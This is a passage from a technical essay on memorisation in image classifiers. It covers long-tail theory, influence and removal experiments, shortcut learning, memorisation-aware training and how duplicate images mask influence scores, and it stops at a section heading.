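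Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error this introduces into an estimate is at most the reciprocal of the number of networks trained on the image, plus the reciprocal of the number trained without it, plus a negligible term. That puts the typical error below about 0.05 with 2,000 networks and below about 0.035 with 4,000. The limit does not depend on the size of the training set, so a million images need no more networks than 50,000 do.

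They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 but only 2,000 for ImageNet, because of the computation required. Each ImageNet network needed 100 passes through the data at about half an hour per pass, so training all 2,000 would have taken a single machine with eight graphics processors about 11 years. A version that retrained only the last layer needed much less computation but failed to detect memorised images. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) suggests that a rough ranking may need fewer networks. In its experiments on text, rankings from two separate batches began to stabilise at 192 networks per batch.

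Because of this shortcut, the score describes networks trained on 70% of the images rather than the full set. With less data, more images have no similar image in the training set, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be for the full set. Larger subsets would reduce this problem but leave fewer networks that had never trained on a given image.

Random error is a bigger worry for pairs than for single images. CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of training and test images with the same class, and even small errors will push some of them over a low threshold. Feldman and Zhang counted a pair as high-influence only if both images had the same class, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. They tested the influence threshold by running the selection twice on CIFAR-100, each time with 2,000 networks.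 The runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other.

### What the removal experiments found

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. So the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and labelling errors. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and redundant given the remaining images.

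This gives the theory only limited support. The difference is only 0.8 points, and removing an image from the training set also removes everything else the network might have learned from it. An unusual photograph of a bobsled could help because the network memorises its label, or because the network learns something from it about sleds in general. The total effect on accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

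The high-influence pairs can, at least partly, because they show where the benefit goes.

| ResNet-50 (a smaller network for MNIST), 2020 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

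MNIST has few pairs, as expected for a dataset with thousands of similar examples of each digit. In the other two datasets, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang consider this important because a training procedure cannot tell the only example of a group from an outlier. But the influence score tends to miss test images that have two equally good matches in the training set, which partly explains why such a high share depend on just one.

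In the most informative experiment, Feldman and Zhang removed only the CIFAR-100 training images that belonged to a high-influence pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. They trained 100 new networks with these images and 100 without. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, a loss of 2.54 points. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, or about 238 additional mistakes, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points. The remaining 0.16 points, from the other 9,112 test images, are within the random variation between runs.

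Removing these training images reduced accuracy on the test images they were paired with, but did almost no damage across the test set as a whole. If they had been teaching the network general features of their classes, the damage should have been more widespread. The result fits the theory's description of memorised images from a rare subpopulation.

For those pairs, there is strong evidence of causation. Each network trained on a random selection of images, much as a medical trial assigns treatments at random, and later removing the training images in those pairs and training new networks confirmed the effect. A fall of nearly 27 points would be hard to explain in any other way. The choice of network mattered little, since three other designs gave similar sets of memorised images and high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100.

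A network may classify the second overhead bobsled correctly by matching the whole picture, including the spray and the angle of the light, without having learned what a bobsled is. The experiments don't rule this out, because a near-duplicate in the test set would produce the same numbers. Feldman and Zhang themselves note that the pairs with the strongest influence are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. The experiments also don't show that memorising was the best the network could have done. Bayat and colleagues argue that memorising exceptions can hide a failure to learn the patterns that would have made memorising them unnecessary.

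Far more images are also memorised than are known to be useful. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had scores above 0.25, and at most one in eighteen of them belonged to a high-influence pair. The theory allows for this, since a model that memorises the useful images also memorises useless outliers. The test set is also too small to show how many memorised images are useful. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000, so many memorised images could be useful for pictures that weren't tested.

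If the theory is right, anything that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy most for the groups with the fewest images. Feldman and Zhang note that earlier work found this in models trained with differential privacy, and they expect the same when engineers compress a network or shorten its training.

### Later tests

The removal result also holds for text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the experiment on three language tasks, using an estimate of self-influence that needs less computation than retraining thousands of networks. On all three, removing the most memorised examples lowered test performance markedly more than removing a random set.

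Memorisation needed a new definition for images without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network called an encoder learns to describe images without being told their classes, for instance by giving similar descriptions to two crops of one photograph. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, measured the distance between an encoder's descriptions of altered versions of the same image. They defined memorisation as the average distance for encoders that had not trained on the image minus the average for encoders that had. On CIFAR-10, both sets of encoders trained on the same 40,000 images, and each set also trained on 5,000 images that the other did not.

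Atypical images again had the highest scores, although no label marked them as exceptions. Different self-supervised methods largely agreed on which images these were, but networks trained with labels produced a substantially different list. Wang and colleagues also report that memorisation made the encoders more useful for later tasks, even when those tasks used a different collection of images or required an output other than a class, such as object outlines. This supports the general claim that memorisation can help, but it fits the long-tail theory less well. In that theory, a memorised image helps with other members of its own rare group, which a different collection may not contain.

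More recent theoretical work considers memorisation of the examples themselves rather than their labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) studies how much information about its training data a model must retain to be accurate. The required amount changes with the number of training examples, at a rate that depends on the problem. How much memorisation is necessary therefore always depends on the amount of data, as does the added error from ignoring singletons in Feldman's model.

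The most direct challenge to this view so far came in July 2026, when Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation without removing any images from the training set. They had already used an extra layer to recover arbitrary tags from a network's internal description of each picture. This time they penalised the network whenever the layer recovered a tag, which pushed it towards descriptions that did not identify individual pictures. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. As a check, they reshuffled the tags on every pass, which left nothing to memorise, and the gain disappeared.

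On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy even when it was weak. This happened with two quite different types of network, so the dataset was probably responsible. The researchers then trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet and found that the penalty helped only when most of the data was present. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have very few images, networks trained with the penalty could no longer predict the rare classes correctly.

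Becker and colleagues propose that suppressing memorisation helps when a class has enough images to show what its members have in common. With too few images, the features they share may be accidental, and a new picture is more likely to resemble one memorised example than to have those features. This proposal is close to the long-tail theory but adds that memorising can do harm where data is plentiful. The theory already included this harm for wrong labels in well-covered groups, and the penalty helped a great deal when the researchers added wrong labels to ImageNet.

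Even the ImageNet gain is not clear evidence that a network does better without memorising. The penalty acted only on the last of twelve layers. The tags became unpredictable there but easier to predict in layers two to six, so the network had moved some of its memorisation to earlier layers. Applying the penalty to all twelve layers suppressed the tags throughout, but test accuracy no longer improved.

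## The view that memorisation takes the place of learning features

The long-tail theory assumes that a network cannot work out a memorised image's label from the rest of the training set. Bayat and colleagues argue that it often could have. In their account, the network relied on a shortcut, a feature that appears with a class in most training images but does not define it, and then memorised the images that the shortcut got wrong. For example, a network that recognises bobsleds by the walled ice track around them has to memorise a photograph of a bobsled parked on a trailer, which it could have classified easily if it had learned the shape that all the bobsleds in the training set share.

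### How memorising can stop learning

In the simplest two-class classifiers, each training image changes the weights in proportion to its error, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the classifier gives the trailer photograph a 30% chance of being a bobsled, the error is 0.7, and training strengthens its response to anything that would raise that probability, including the sled's shape. Once the classifier has memorised the picture and gives it 99%, the error is only 0.01. The errors on the ordinary photographs are just as small, because the classifier already recognises them by the ice track. It now labels every training image correctly, and the weights change so little that it learns almost nothing more about what a bobsled looks like.

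Bayat and colleagues study this in an artificial task, which they describe as telling cows from camels. Each picture is a list of numbers in three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

Here $x_y$ stands for the animal, $x_a$ for the background (grass or sand), and $\epsilon$ for example-specific features, which are random details that differ from picture to picture and are unrelated to the animal or the background. In training, the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand. In the test set, it matches in only half. The factor $\gamma$, set to 5, makes the background easier to learn than the animal.

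Without the random details, the classifier first learned to use the background, which was enough to classify most of the training pictures correctly. It could then fit the cows on sand only by using the animal, so it eventually classified new pictures correctly on either background. With the details, it memorised the cows on sand and never switched to using the animal. It made no training errors in either case.

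They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers, in the limit of a very large training set and very weak regularisation. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures approaches 100% if the pictures have no random details. If they do, its answer for a new picture always follows the background, so it is right only half the time on the test set. The proof assumes that the details of different pictures barely overlap and that the shortcut is strong compared with the total amount of detail. Under these assumptions, the failure occurs even if the shortcut holds for only slightly more than half of the training pictures. In this model, a shortcut therefore does lasting harm only if the classifier can also memorise.

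Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse how the shortcut gets ahead in the first place. If a share $\alpha$ of the images follows the shortcut, a network learns it first whenever

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the real feature. With 90% of images following the shortcut, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.8, so a background only 1.25 times as strong as the animal would be enough. With 60%, it would have to be five times as strong.

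The cow-and-camel model is biased against memorisation, however. It gives each picture new random noise as its details, so memorising one picture can never help with another. In real photographs, some details recur. The spray and odd angle in one overhead shot of a bobsled may well appear in another, and the long-tail theory depends on this. The proof shows that memorising can take the place of learning features, but it can't show that memorised details are useless in real photographs.

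### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation is not always harmful, and they use a second artificial task to distinguish three regimes. In this task, a model predicts a number from one real feature, but the training labels contain random errors. They trained three models until each fitted its labels almost perfectly, varying only the size of the example-specific details between models.

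- In "good" memorisation, with small details, the model learned the true curve and used the details to absorb the label errors. Its predictions jumped to the wrong label at each training point and followed the true curve everywhere else.
- In "bad" memorisation, with details ten times larger, the model relied on them so much that it learned the curve only partly. This is the regime of the cows on sand.
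- In "ugly" memorisation, with no details at all, the model could fit the errors only by bending the curve itself through every wrong label, and it failed on new data.

Removing the details gave the best result in the first task and the worst in this one, because it has wrong labels, which no real feature can explain. If a network is going to fit those labels anyway, memorising them separately does less damage.

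Even in the good regime, memorised errors do no harm but don't improve any other prediction. Feldman makes a stronger claim for rare images, which is that memorising them improves predictions on other images.

### Training against the shortcut

If a network memorises exceptions because a shortcut has already settled everything else, it should help to make the shortcut worthless during training. Memorisation-aware training, or MAT, is Bayat and colleagues' attempt to do this. They first train two helper networks, each on a random half of the training set, by a procedure that encourages both to lean on shortcuts. Every training image then gets a prediction from the helper that did not train on it, which cannot have memorised it. A new network trains with the penalty

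$$-\log\, \text{softmax}\big(f(x) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big)_y$$

where $f(x)$ are its own scores, $y$ is the correct class, and $\bar p$ are the helpers' probabilities, corrected for how often each of their answers goes with each true class.

Suppose the helpers rely on the background and give "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. Before training, the new network's own scores are equal, so the combined probabilities are the helpers'. If the training set contains 90 cows on grass and 10 on sand, each cow on grass has an error of 0.1, and together they push the network towards "grass means cow" with a strength of 9. Each cow on sand has an error of 0.9, and together they push against it equally hard, so the network gains nothing by learning the background. All 100 cows push it towards the animal's shape, with a total strength of 18, while details unique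 to one picture get a push of at most 0.9. Giving the exceptions more weight is less reliable. In a small experiment with a linear classifier, shifting the scores changed the final solution, while reweighting changed only the path of training.

Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on two image collections and two text collections. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". CivilComments contains toxic and harmless online comments. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The models in these results were trained and tuned without group labels.

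| Accuracy, published 2025 | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% | 66.4% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 54.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.1% | 67.9% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 81.3% | 67.2% | 85.7% | 68.1% |

On CelebA, the worst group, blond men, gained almost 36 points while the average fell by three. The gain hardly changes an ordinary test score because blond men make up just 0.9% of the training set. At that share, a gain of 36 points would add only 0.3 points to the average.

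The table shows that MAT reduces reliance on shortcuts, at least for images, but not that it does so by reducing memorisation. An older method uses the same kind of mistakes on held-out examples to sort the examples into groups, then trains a network to do well on the group where it performs worst. It equalled MAT on Waterbirds, came within a point on CelebA and MultiNLI, and did four points better on CivilComments.

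The self-influence scores, which Bayat and colleagues estimated for Waterbirds with a fast approximation, are better evidence. After ordinary training, waterbirds on land had higher scores than waterbirds on water. That alone proves little, since the long-tail theory also predicts high scores in a group of only 56 images. But after MAT, the two groups had similar and generally lower scores. The network trained with MAT could apparently predict those 56 images from the rest of the training set, so memorising them had not been necessary.

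Fazla and Hashemi got a similar result by changing only the training data. They scored how much of each image's difficulty came from the shortcut and how much from the real feature, then used the two scores to choose 10% of the training set, favouring images that the shortcut does not fit. Ordinary training on this tenth of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the full set and 62.2% for a random tenth. The network could still have memorised these images, but it learned the birds' features once the shortcut no longer fitted most of them, as the cow-and-camel account predicts.

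### Memorisation in separate neurons

Other researchers have looked for where in the network the exceptions are memorised. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons, the network's basic computing units, is critical for memorising minority images. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowers training accuracy on minority images but lowers it very little on majority images.

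Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tested whether such neurons also do harm. They took 100 blond men and 100 other faces from CelebA's training set and, for each face, switched off the most important neurons one by one until the network's prediction changed. This took fewer neurons for the blond men. In about three-quarters of cases, switching off one blond man's neurons improved the network's accuracy on new images of the worst-performing group. If memorising him had helped the network recognise other blond men, accuracy should usually have fallen.

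They then used example-tied dropout, which *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) had introduced for wrongly labelled images. This technique splits the neurons of one layer into two sets. All training images share the first set, and each image also gets its own fixed, random selection from the second. Details useful for only one image tend to collect in that image's selection, and the finished network runs with the second set switched off.

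In a trial on CelebA, the same trained network had a worst-group accuracy of about 45% with the private neurons on and about 80% with them off. In a benchmark with settings tuned for each method, the gain over ordinary training was smaller.

| Worst-group accuracy, 2025 | Ordinary training | Example-tied dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 85.9% |
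| MultiNLI (text) | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% |

The results depend heavily on how many neurons the images share. In a separate check on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 71.7% when the images shared a fifth of the layer, but fell to 56.1%, well below ordinary training, when they shared half. On the chest X-rays, all three settings in that check did worse than ordinary training. With more shared neurons, the network probably has room to memorise in them as well, so switching off the private ones achieves less.

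### A network that memorised less and learned less

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, May 2026) found that networks that memorised more generalised better, the opposite of what one might expect if memorisation takes the place of learning. The researchers photographed the same slices of prostate tissue as ordinary colour images of stained tissue and in ten bands of infrared light, which carry more chemical information. They then trained identical networks to find tumours in 9,639 small tiles. The networks for stained tissue reached 83.9% on new patients, and the infrared networks reached 76.4%.

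To compare memorisation, they removed the hardest 5% of training tiles, retrained the networks, and measured how far accuracy on those tiles fell. Hardness combined several signs, such as how late in training a network learned a tile and how often it then forgot it. By this measure, the stained-tissue networks memorised more than the infrared networks, by 4.9 points. Removing the hard tiles left the stained-tissue networks' accuracy on new patients about the same, but raised that of the infrared networks by 2.36 points.

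Oh and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. A tile's average infrared spectrum predicts fairly well whether the tile contains a tumour, so a network can fit most of the training set without learning much about the shapes of cells and glands. When they reduced every tile to its average spectrum, which removes all shapes, the infrared networks' accuracy on new patients changed by less than half a point. The same reduction lowered the stained-tissue networks' accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared networks used some spatial detail to fit their training tiles, but this did not improve their accuracy on new patients. The researchers think these networks fitted the tiles that the average spectrum didn't by using other weak patterns that several tiles shared, and memorised fewer of them individually. Example-tied dropout, which targets individual memorisation, raised accuracy by only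 2.4 points.

The first half of Bayat and colleagues' account fits this case well, since a shortcut that covered most of the data stopped the networks from learning more, but the second half doesn't, because memorisation did not replace the missing learning. The experiment is fairly rough, though, because removing 5% of the tiles together can take out a whole group of similar images, and the score then counts anything the network learned from that group as memorisation. The gain of 2.36 points is also small compared with the margin of about five points on the infrared networks' accuracy, although comparing the same patient splits before and after removal should be more precise than that.

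### When suppressing memorisation helps and when it hurts

Becker and colleagues' penalty on image-specific features comes closest to a direct test of this view. It helped on ImageNet and hurt on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet gain grew from 1.5 to 2.2 points when they used ten sets of random tags instead of one, which makes image-specific features easier to detect. To check that the penalty had removed information from the last layer, they then trained an extra layer on the penalised network. It recovered only 14.65% of the tags, compared with about 70% without the penalty. When they gave 10% of the ImageNet pictures wrong labels, the penalised network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still nearly all the correct ones.

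The CIFAR-100 result is a problem for the idea that a network will learn the real features once it can't memorise. The penalised network fitted its training set as well as before but did worse on new images. In the cow-and-camel model, the animal is the only thing left to learn when memorising is impossible. If a real network instead learns accidental patterns, as Becker and colleagues propose, preventing memorisation can make it rely more on shortcuts.

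On ImageNet-LT, the penalised network failed to learn the rare classes with fewer than about 80 training images, as the long-tail theory would predict. Larger classes sometimes improved. The number of images per class can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty also did harm on CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class. The variety within a class and the number of misleading patterns its images happen to share presumably matter too.

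Memorising images may also help in ways that the cow-and-camel model leaves out. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a linear model that memorises rare features separately can give correct answers on combinations of them that never occurred in training. Their experiments with neural networks on simple data show the same effect, but its strength depends on the network's design.

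These results conflict less than they seem to, because the exceptions are of different kinds. The waterbirds on land are rare only in their background, and the network can learn the bird from hundreds of other training images that show waterbirds on water. CelebA likewise has 1,387 blond men but many thousands of blond women. Suppressing memorisation helps in such cases, particularly if the test gives the exceptions more weight than the training set did. A singleton from a rare subpopulation may share very little with the rest of its class, in which case its own details are the network's best guide to the next image of that kind. What to expect for small groups between these extremes is less clear. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that one proof that memorising singletons is necessary may not extend to groups with more than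 one image.

Test images copied from the training set complicate the comparison, because memorisation helps classify them whether or not it helps with new images. Becker and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment on ciFAIR-100, Barz and Denzler's version with the copies replaced, and the penalty did less damage there. So part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100 came from test images that were already in the training set.

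## Whether the influential images are copies or members of rare kinds

In Feldman and Zhang's 2020 study, the memorised photographs in high-influence pairs added about 2.5 points to test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The accuracy figures would look the same whether the pairs are copies or separate photographs of something rare. If they are copies, the gain results from how the dataset's makers collected their pictures and will vanish on new photographs. If they are separate photographs, the network has generalised from a single example, as the long-tail theory predicts.

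### What the pairs look like

Feldman and Zhang examined the pairs and found that those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, especially in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were separate photographs that looked very similar. These lower-influence pairs are the best direct evidence that memorising rare images helps a classifier label new ones.

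Feldman and Zhang judged the pairs by eye, however, and their paper doesn't count how many were of each sort. In a failed experiment, they tried an estimator that saved computation by retraining only a network's last layer. It produced 457 pairs above the influence threshold, but they saw no similarity in most of them, which is some reassurance that they weren't finding a resemblance in every pair they looked at.

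A pair can be copies even if its influence is low. Influence can exceed 0.4 only if networks trained without the matching picture get the test image wrong at least 40% of the time, because otherwise their accuracy can't improve that much. A near-duplicate of an easy picture may therefore have no influence at all. If the 80% figure holds for all 2,691 pairs in the three datasets, at most about 540 had an influence above 0.4. Barz and Denzler had found 891 test images with a match in CIFAR-100 alone, so at least 350 of those would have had no match with an influence above 0.4.

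The 80% is also a share of pairs, which could be quite different from the share of the accuracy gain. Suppose a fifth of the pairs have an average influence of 0.55 and the rest average 0.20. The overall average is then 0.27, close to the 27-point drop that Feldman and Zhang measured on the affected CIFAR-100 images. The top fifth would supply 0.11 of the 0.27, or about 40% of the gain. Copies could therefore account for a good part of the gain even if most pairs are separate photographs.

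### Where copying ends

Many pairs are hard to put in either category. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorisation in image networks, treats resized and slightly cropped versions as duplicates but calls the term ambiguous for photographs of the same painting or consecutive frames of a video. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which examines the remaining errors on ImageNet, found a test photograph of two dogs playing whose ten nearest neighbours in the training set all showed the same dogs. For a picture of a loudspeaker, eight of the ten nearest neighbours showed the same equipment, with labels such as "CD player" and "cassette player".

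The long-tail theory doesn't settle such cases, because a photo session can count as a very small subpopulation. Memorising one picture of the two dogs may well help with the other pictures from that afternoon. But under the theory, the benefit depends on how often pictures from the group will appear in future, and a random split of the dataset makes it look as if pictures from that session will keep appearing. In general they won't, though they might in a private photo library, where new pictures come in series. Whether the gain is an artefact therefore depends partly on where the classifier will be used.

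### How copies hide one another

Copies that can replace one another all get low leave-one-out scores, and training on random subsets only partly solves the problem. Suppose a test photograph of a bobsled has two copies in the training set, A and B. Networks classify it correctly 95% of the time if they train with both copies, 94% with one and 30% with neither. Together the copies raise accuracy by 65 points, but leaving out either one lowers it by only 1 point.

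Feldman and Zhang's estimator does better because it trains on random 70% subsets, some of which contain neither copy. Among the networks trained with A, about 70% also have B, so their average accuracy on the test image is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.94 = 0.947.$$

Among those trained without A, about 70% still have B, and the other 30% have no copy at all:

$$0.7 \times 0.94 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.748.$$

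The estimated influence of A is the difference, 0.199. This is above the usual threshold of 0.15, but much smaller than the combined influence of the copies.

Now add a third copy, C, and assume that accuracy with all three is still 95%. A random subset contains both B and C with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just one of them with probability 0.42, and neither with probability 0.09. The averages with and without A are

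$$0.49 \times 0.95 + 0.42 \times 0.95 + 0.09 \times 0.94 = 0.949,$$

$$0.49 \times 0.95 + 0.42 \times 0.94 + 0.09 \times 0.30 = 0.887.$$

A, B and C now each have an influence of about 0.06, so the test image no longer appears in the list of high-influence pairs, even though classifying it correctly still depends on copies.

| Copies in the full training set | Influence of one copy, leave-one-out | Influence, 70% subsets | Influence, 50% subsets |
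|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

A copy makes a large difference only to networks that trained on none of the other copies. With 70% subsets, each extra copy multiplies the share of such networks by about 0.3. The last column falls more slowly because smaller subsets leave out all the copies more often. However, networks trained on half the data are less like the network being studied.

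The memorisation threshold can also remove the pair. Suppose A is as hard to classify as the test image, and networks trained on A always classify it correctly. If there is one other copy, A's memorisation score is 1 − 0.748 = 0.252, just above Feldman and Zhang's cutoff of 0.25. With two other copies, it is 1 − 0.887 = 0.113.

If either of two copies is enough for the model to classify a test image correctly, neither can have an influence much above 0.3, so test images with two copies in the training set fall in the range that Feldman and Zhang describe as mostly separate photographs. Test images with three or more copies may not appear at all. But separate photographs of a rare kind can also make one another redundant, so masking hides some of the evidence for the long-tail theory too. Without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing, we can't say which way masking biases the comparison.

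### Masking in real data

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, observed masking in CIFAR-10. They measured how well an attacker could tell from a network's scores whether a picture was in its training set. When they removed 5,275 duplicates from the training data, some of the remaining pictures became much easier to detect. For the five pictures that changed most, removing one or two copies explained the whole effect, raising the attacker's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is always being right.

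Training images also masked pictures they did not duplicate, though less strongly. Carlini and colleagues chose ten such pictures whose detectability had risen most after the 5,000 most exposed training images were removed. Removing just 25 training images for each of the ten raised the advantage by 22 points, compared with 8 points for randomly chosen pictures.

Language models show the same pattern. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in a training set of two million. Among these, the number of near-duplicates correlated with the memorisation score at −0.39, so articles with more copies tended to have lower scores. Any one training article also had little influence on test articles built from a common template, because many similar articles shared the effect.

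The pairs of articles resemble the pairs of photographs. At the highest influence, the training and test texts were almost identical. One pair had the same text, and the web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". At intermediate influence, the texts were often reports of the same event, and some shared whole paragraphs. Deciding whether these texts are copies is as difficult as it is for two photographs from one series.

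Whether masking is a fault depends on what the measure is for. Usynin and colleagues note that researchers who estimate the value of training data have criticised leave-one-out scores for ignoring duplicates, while others prefer them for that reason when the aim is to find rare information. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, no single document is responsible for the model learning it. A low score is misleading in a search for copies, though, because the model's correct answer on a test image can depend entirely on a group of training images that each score close to zero.

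A similar problem affects tests of image generators. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) flags a generated picture as a possible copy if its second-nearest training image is more than 1.82 times as far away as its nearest. If the training set contained two copies of the same photograph, both would be almost equally far from a generated copy of it, and the test would miss that copy. The researchers therefore removed duplicates from the training set before running the test.

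### Looking at every influence at once

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used masking to find near-duplicates. For each example, they compared how strongly every training example, including itself, influences the model's prediction for it. Their main measure divides the largest influence by the second largest. The ratio should be high for an example with no close match, because no other training example can replace it. If the example has a copy, the two influences should be similar and the ratio close to 1.

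In the bobsled case, one of the two copies had a memorisation score of 0.252. By the same arithmetic, the other copy's influence on it is 0.982 − 0.790 = 0.192, so the memorisation score is about 1.3 times the influence.

They first tried this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using questions and answers. They added 100 groups of five near-duplicates, made by replacing one word or word fragment in the answer, to 1,000 unique records. Then they trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records.

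| Average per record, 2025 | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on itself (reduction in the model's error measure) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the training answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, yet the models reproduced their answers far more closely. Anyone who ranked the records by self-influence would have concluded that the models had memorised the ones with near-duplicates less. The ratio separated the two groups much better.

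The researchers then trained 1,000 image networks on random selections from 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Among pictures with above-median self-influence, they took the six with the lowest ratios. For all six, the most influential other picture was a visible near-duplicate. In the clearest case, the picture's influence on itself was 0.6680 and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681.

Six pictures from the extreme end of a list are a small test, and Meeus and colleagues don't report how many near-duplicates the method missed. If a picture has many copies, all the influences may be too small to distinguish from noise. A low ratio shows only that two pictures are nearly interchangeable to the network. Copies should usually be better substitutes for each other than separate photographs of a rare kind, but nobody has established a ratio that separates the two cases, so someone still has to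 look at the pictures.

### How to separate the two readings

One could check this by repeating the search for high-influence pairs on the de-duplicated ciFAIR-100, but nobody seems to have published such a rerun. Becker and colleagues came closest with their 2026 test of suppressed memorisation on ciFAIR-100, but they didn't measure influence. Part of the answer may not require new training, because Feldman and Zhang published their CIFAR-100 scores. One could mark which of their 888 affected test images Barz and Denzler replaced, then count the pairs that remain.

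Even that count would probably include some copies. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR-10, possibly because Barz and Denzler compared each test image only with its single nearest neighbour. A rerun with fewer pairs would show how many involved copies, but not that the others help with new photographs.

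A stronger experiment would remove whole groups of copies, which avoids masking, and then test the networks on new photographs of the same rare kind. For the overhead bobsled, researchers would remove the training photograph and all its near-duplicates, retrain, and test on other people's overhead photographs of different sleds. Suppose accuracy on the original test image falls from 95% to 30%. If accuracy on the new photographs is 30% both before and after the removal, the influence came from copying. If it falls from 60% to 30%, the memorised photograph was helping the network classify the whole subpopulation.

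Some of the loss could come from having fewer bobsleds to learn from. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) addresses this problem in programs that grade image captions. It retrains the programs without the duplicates, then compares how far performance falls on duplicated test samples and on the rest of the test set. A general loss of quality should affect both groups, while a loss of memorisation should affect only the duplicated samples. The bobsled experiment could use ordinary bobsled photographs as the comparison group.

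Removing the entire rare kind in a separate run would also help. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* uses circles and stars to illustrate the difference between removing some examples of a concept and removing all of them. A model trained without two of the circles still recognises circles because plenty of others remain, but removing two stars may make it fail on stars if there were few to begin with. Removing a whole concept may be impossible in practice, according to the paper, because one may be unable to list every example of it.

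The experiment most like group removal so far is from 2023, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP. Removing the images closest to the sketches also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, a separate set of artistic renditions, to 69.4%, almost the same as the 69.5% that remained after they removed the images closest to ImageNet-R itself. This suggests that many of the images closest to the sketches helped as examples of a style and not as copies of particular test pictures. However, the two sets of removed images may overlap, and artistic renditions are not a rare kind of image on the web.

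For the rare kinds in CIFAR-100, the retraining would be manageable, since a removal experiment needs far fewer networks than the search for pairs. It would be harder to find new photographs of a kind that appears only once in 50,000 pictures. The new photographs would also need screening for near-duplicates. When Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet in 2019, they compared each candidate with its 30 nearest neighbours under three measures of similarity and checked the closest pairs by hand.

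## What high confidence on a hard image shows

Retraining a classifier with and without a group of copies would show whether it can recognise overhead bobsleds or only one photograph of a bobsled. People who use a classifier can rarely do this, because they have only the finished network and its confidence, which for the second overhead photograph was 0.97. Networks tend to give low confidence on hard images, so high confidence on one needs an explanation. A near-copy in the training set is one of several possible explanations, so the 0.97 alone does not show that the network recognised the sled.

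### How late a network settles on its answer

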